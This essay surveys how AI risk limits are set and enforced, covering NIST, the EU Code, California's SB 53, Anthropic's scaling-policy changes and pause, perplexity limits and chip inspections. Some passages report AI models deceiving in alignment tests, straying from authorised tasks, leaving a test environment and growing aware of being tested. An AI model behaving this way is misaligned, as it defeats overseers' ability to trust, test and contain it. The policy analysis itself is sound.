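The main risk-management standards let the organisation that creates a risk decide what level is acceptable. The AI framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that companies define their "risk tolerances" but gives little guidance on how. An organisation following the general standard from ISO, the international standards body, also sets its own criteria and compares its risks with them. One technique in a related standard is to work out how much risk an organisation can bear without endangering its own stability, but a company could stay within that limit while exposing the public to great danger.

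The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more demanding. Developers still write their own acceptance criteria, but they must include a safety margin for errors and explain why they went ahead with a release. A signatory may put a model on the EU market only if it determines that the systemic risk is acceptable, according to the law firm CMS in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. Developers can estimate risk in words, such as "moderate", or in numbers. Two companies could therefore both comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

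A risk threshold needs both a severity of harm and a maximum probability, and California has defined only the severity. Its 2024 bill SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. As *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes, both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Neither law sets a maximum probability. The paper proposes common limits on misuse that would supply one, based on expected harm (probability multiplied by severity).

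These laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover. SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the same as in the rescinded US executive order and ten times the EU's. Supporters like compute thresholds because they are objective and easy to check, and because they spare small companies. Critics reply that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly argued that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

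Private-sector respondents to the OECD survey slightly disagreed with using compute to pick out systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents agreed (0.79). In the accompanying public consultation, the most common view among those who discussed compute was that regulators should combine it with other thresholds. The EU does this to some extent, since the European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. This is a sensible way to use a crude measure, but it will miss a dangerous small model that nobody has thought to examine.

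### The safety engineers' objection

Some safety engineers think AI companies use the terms of their field without its rigour. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that societies decided decades ago how much risk to accept from nuclear and defence systems. They say AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced established methods with poorly defined ones, and use speculative existential risks and talk of an arms race to justify lower standards. Khlaaf and West want AI in military and other safety-critical systems to meet the thresholds that already apply to those systems.

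This argument is strong where AI becomes part of a system with a known purpose. If a language model helps to control a power station, the station's risk limit should not become looser because the model is hard to analyse. The argument is less helpful for a general-purpose model that criminals might use against thousands of targets. Traditional safety engineering starts from a specific use and setting, and nobody can list all the uses of such a model in advance. Khlaaf and West are still right that companies should not decide for everyone how much danger is tolerable.

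### Could any risk of extinction be acceptable?

The usual methods fail when the possible harm is human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies safety engineering to frontier AI, notes that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero, however small, is still infinite, so no safeguard could make the risk acceptable. Under ALARP, the developer could never stop adding safeguards, because no cost would be disproportionate.

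This reasoning leads to something like a red line, but it rules out too much. It would forbid any activity that could conceivably cause extinction. It could equally forbid a ban on AI, if AI had some chance of preventing a deadly pandemic. A regulator therefore needs either a finite limit or a rule about which scenarios are plausible enough to count.

Existing safety limits imply very different thresholds for the risk of human extinction from AI. If an AI system had a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be at the level British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable. But with about eight billion people alive, that is an average of 8,000 deaths a year. Regulators also tend to be stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. The most lenient limit that Koessler and colleagues report for 1,000 deaths is one in a million a year. If the limit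 tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, the probability of extinction would have to be below about one in eight trillion a year. No existing method could show that an advanced AI system meets that standard.

It is also unclear who could accept such a risk on other people's behalf. Airline passengers choose to fly, and people who live near a nuclear plant can vote for the government that regulates it. The risk of extinction from AI would fall on everyone, including future generations and the billions of people who can't vote in the countries where the leading developers are based. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, but even a democratic government has no mandate from people in other countries. An international agreement would be more legitimate, but requiring every country's consent would give each one a veto. The resulting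 delay could also harm people who never consented to it, such as those who die of diseases that AI might have cured. Meanwhile, companies accept some risk on everyone's behalf each time they release a model, usually without saying how much.

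## Do limits hold when they are reached, and what would make them enforceable?

An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model gains a specified ability, certain safeguards will be in place or work will stop. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. The threshold might be a better than 10% chance of success, with the model's help, for someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months but no relevant expertise. The developer would have to stop determined users from getting this advice and make it highly unlikely that terrorists could steal the weights. Until it could do both, it should not deploy or even store the model.

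Companies prefer such commitments to bans because, until the ability appears, a company mainly has to run tests and prepare its safeguards. People who disagree about the danger can also accept the same commitment, since those who expect the ability soon also expect real safeguards, while those who think it may never arrive expect little more than testing.

The drawback is that a company makes the promise before keeping it requires much sacrifice. A sceptic who replied to *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* described the plan as racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. Karnofsky didn't expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and wanted outside auditors and eventually regulation. He also suggested an escape clause that would let a company abandon its commitments if a less careful rival was close to building more capable models.

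### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and it held in its first serious test. By May 2025 the company could no longer argue convincingly that its models gave novices little help with chemical and biological weapons, so it introduced stricter safeguards, including programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubts that Anthropic would have achieved this protection without the policy. He is not neutral, since he joined the company in January 2025 and led the policy's later rewrite. But the work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and a written requirement plausibly helped.

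Anthropic also loosened parts of the policy. The first version required stricter safeguards for models capable of autonomous replication. In October 2024 the company made this capability a "checkpoint", which led to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards but did not automatically require them. In May 2025, the month the stricter safeguards took effect, it stopped requiring its security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason for each change, and both reasons may be sound. But when a company can rewrite its own limits, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is fixing a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

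In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could not show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high either. Newer models also arrived before such studies were complete. Governments had acted slowly, and no single company could provide some of the safeguards that later thresholds might require.

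The company mainly argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is reasonable, but it applies to almost any voluntary limit once the limit becomes burdensome.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund concluded that dropping the promise was better than keeping one the company wouldn't honour. They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. An outside organisation could instead judge whether a company has reached its threshold, but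 Anthropic argued that no well-established organisation could yet do this.

Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its close competitors can make such a case and it has not matched their safeguards. It does not promise to delay in a close race where some competitors can't make that case.

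### The tests of autumn 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set the threshold for automated research at a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. Under version 3.0, crossing the threshold led to more security research, closer monitoring of internal AI development and outside review of risk reports, but did not require a halt.

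Outside access had already proved useful. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR also found that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because publishing it might help other developers, so the public has to trust METR's judgment.

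Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

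The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, put the median delay to dangerous capabilities at 2 to 3 days, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. Anthropic continues its other research during the six weeks and, when pretraining begins, can use any better methods it has found. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow progress further.

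Anthropic slowed down nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. It chose the safety standard, the length of the delay and the resumption date, and nobody outside the company could have required a longer delay.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a product launch for safety. But OpenAI designed and graded the tests itself, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. We can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would accept a delay long enough to put it behind its competitors.

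### Would a red line have held?

Red lines on frontier capabilities have no comparable record because no international authority enforces them. In July 2026 an OpenAI model left its test environment. OpenAI could judge the event by its own rules. The scientists who drew the Beijing red lines could have protested, but they had no power to investigate or to stop the company. A red line would have prevented OpenAI from arguing that its safeguards were good enough to continue, but it would not have settled who decides whether a model has crossed the line.

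Clear lines can also fail after everyone agrees they have been crossed. In 2012 President Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. The following year a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, but the United States called off planned air strikes and accepted a deal to remove Syria's declared stockpile. International investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for further chemical attacks.

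### Five requirements, applied to self-improvement

An enforceable limit of either kind needs:

- a precise definition of what it forbids or requires
- a test that can show whether a developer has crossed it
- access for outsiders to run or check that test
- an authority able to stop the work
- a consequence that makes breaking the limit a bad bargain.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, is hard to define precisely. Amodei notes that companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data and to speed up the calculations on their chips. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. A rule has to set its limit somewhere between these two cases.

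Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Inspectors could check what the model had worked on without having to decide whether an intelligence explosion had begun. They would still need to define "significantly more capable", since a company might split one big improvement into many small ones.

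Lifland predicts that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even assuming, generously, that it applied to every small improvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which he expects would delay full automation by about two weeks if it stayed in force. Both delays are longer than the one he expects from the six-week pause in pretraining.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist instead recommends basing limits on a measurement of the model itself, perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026).

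| Requirement | Waiting period | Perplexity limit |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | No use of a much stronger model to improve later ones for 60–90 days | No model that predicts text better than an agreed score |
| Test | Records of what the model worked on | Score on a shared set of texts |
| Outside access | Evaluators inside the company | Auditors who can read training code and data |
| Authority | A proposed government agency | Not named |
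| Consequence | Still to be set by law | None beyond the companies' own commitment |

### The dispute over perplexity

A language model reads text as a series of tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then its average loss over *N* tokens is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. It is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better models have lower scores.

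*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants companies to agree on a log-perplexity limit and not cross it until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning. This makes the limit an if-then commitment rather than a red line. Its advantage over a compute threshold is that it also reflects better training methods. One person whose reaction Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* favoured it over compute alone because much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

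Davidmanheim objected that companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. Suppose a model gives a certain word a probability of one quarter. The loss per token is 1.39 if the word is one token, but 0.69 if it is two tokens with a probability of one half each, even though the model predicts the word equally well. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear closer to the limit. Regulators could fix this by measuring loss per character on the same texts.

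Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Kaplan fears that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the time while the limit is in force to find better training methods.

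Developers could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a developer builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would appear very weak. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they could read the training code and data.

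Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a perplexity limit as part of a wider set of rules, because it would slow progress and regulators could amend it as they learned. They worry that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, then advance very quickly once someone lifted or broke the limit. Kaplan's objections are a strong case against using perplexity alone, but a second limit on reinforcement learning could partly answer them.

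### Inspecting chips or testing models

Inspectors could check compliance with some limits by looking at hardware. The largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips, in data centres whose size and power supply make them hard to hide. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could record who buys them. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. The developer would later give a record of the training run to inspectors, who would check that the snapshots matched it.

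This method suits limits on computation, including the caps on computing power for AI research that Lifland prefers to rules based on a model's capabilities. Inspectors don't have to judge how dangerous a model is, and a rival government may be more willing to let them into a data centre than to hand over its best model's weights. But chip inspections, like compute thresholds, can miss better training methods and dangerous small models. The same chips can also be used to serve customers or to do research, so inspectors need a way to tell which is happening.

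Testing a model can reveal a dangerous ability regardless of how much computation produced it, but a poor score may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompts or tools. The Carnegie Endowment paper concedes that tests will probably never rule out a dangerous ability completely. Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested, which would make good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

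Governments will probably need both chip inspections to find large projects and model tests to examine them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty along these lines, in which a compute threshold would determine which projects need audits and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Small models would still need separate rules.

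### What governments did in 2026

Governments and campaigners made several appeals in 2026 but did not create an international authority of this kind. In September a group of leaders called for human control of frontier AI, and campaigners issued a statement on recursive self-improvement. The UN Secretary-General asked governments to act within a year. The Paris Call followed in November, but it set no shared risk limits and did not include the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based. By early December governments had not agreed on red lines, which the *Global Call* had urged them to do by the end of the year.

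Chinese Premier Li Qiang also told the World Economic Forum in January 2024 that AI development should have a red line that must not be crossed. He did not define it or propose inspections, so the remark shows some political support for a limit but leaves open what China would accept. In September 2026, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each government learn of a dangerous event in the other country, but it can't stop a developer.

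Amodei supports coordination with China but wants to keep export controls on chips, and he considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If he is right, a domestic law could gain time for safety work but could not make the risk very small by itself.

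*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals from members of the US Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
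| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harms and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting the five requirements, because it combines outside access with the power to stop work and a financial consequence. Its regulators would still have to define and measure the growth of capabilities, and could run into the same problems that a perplexity limit has. Most of its measures would also start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI may help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027.
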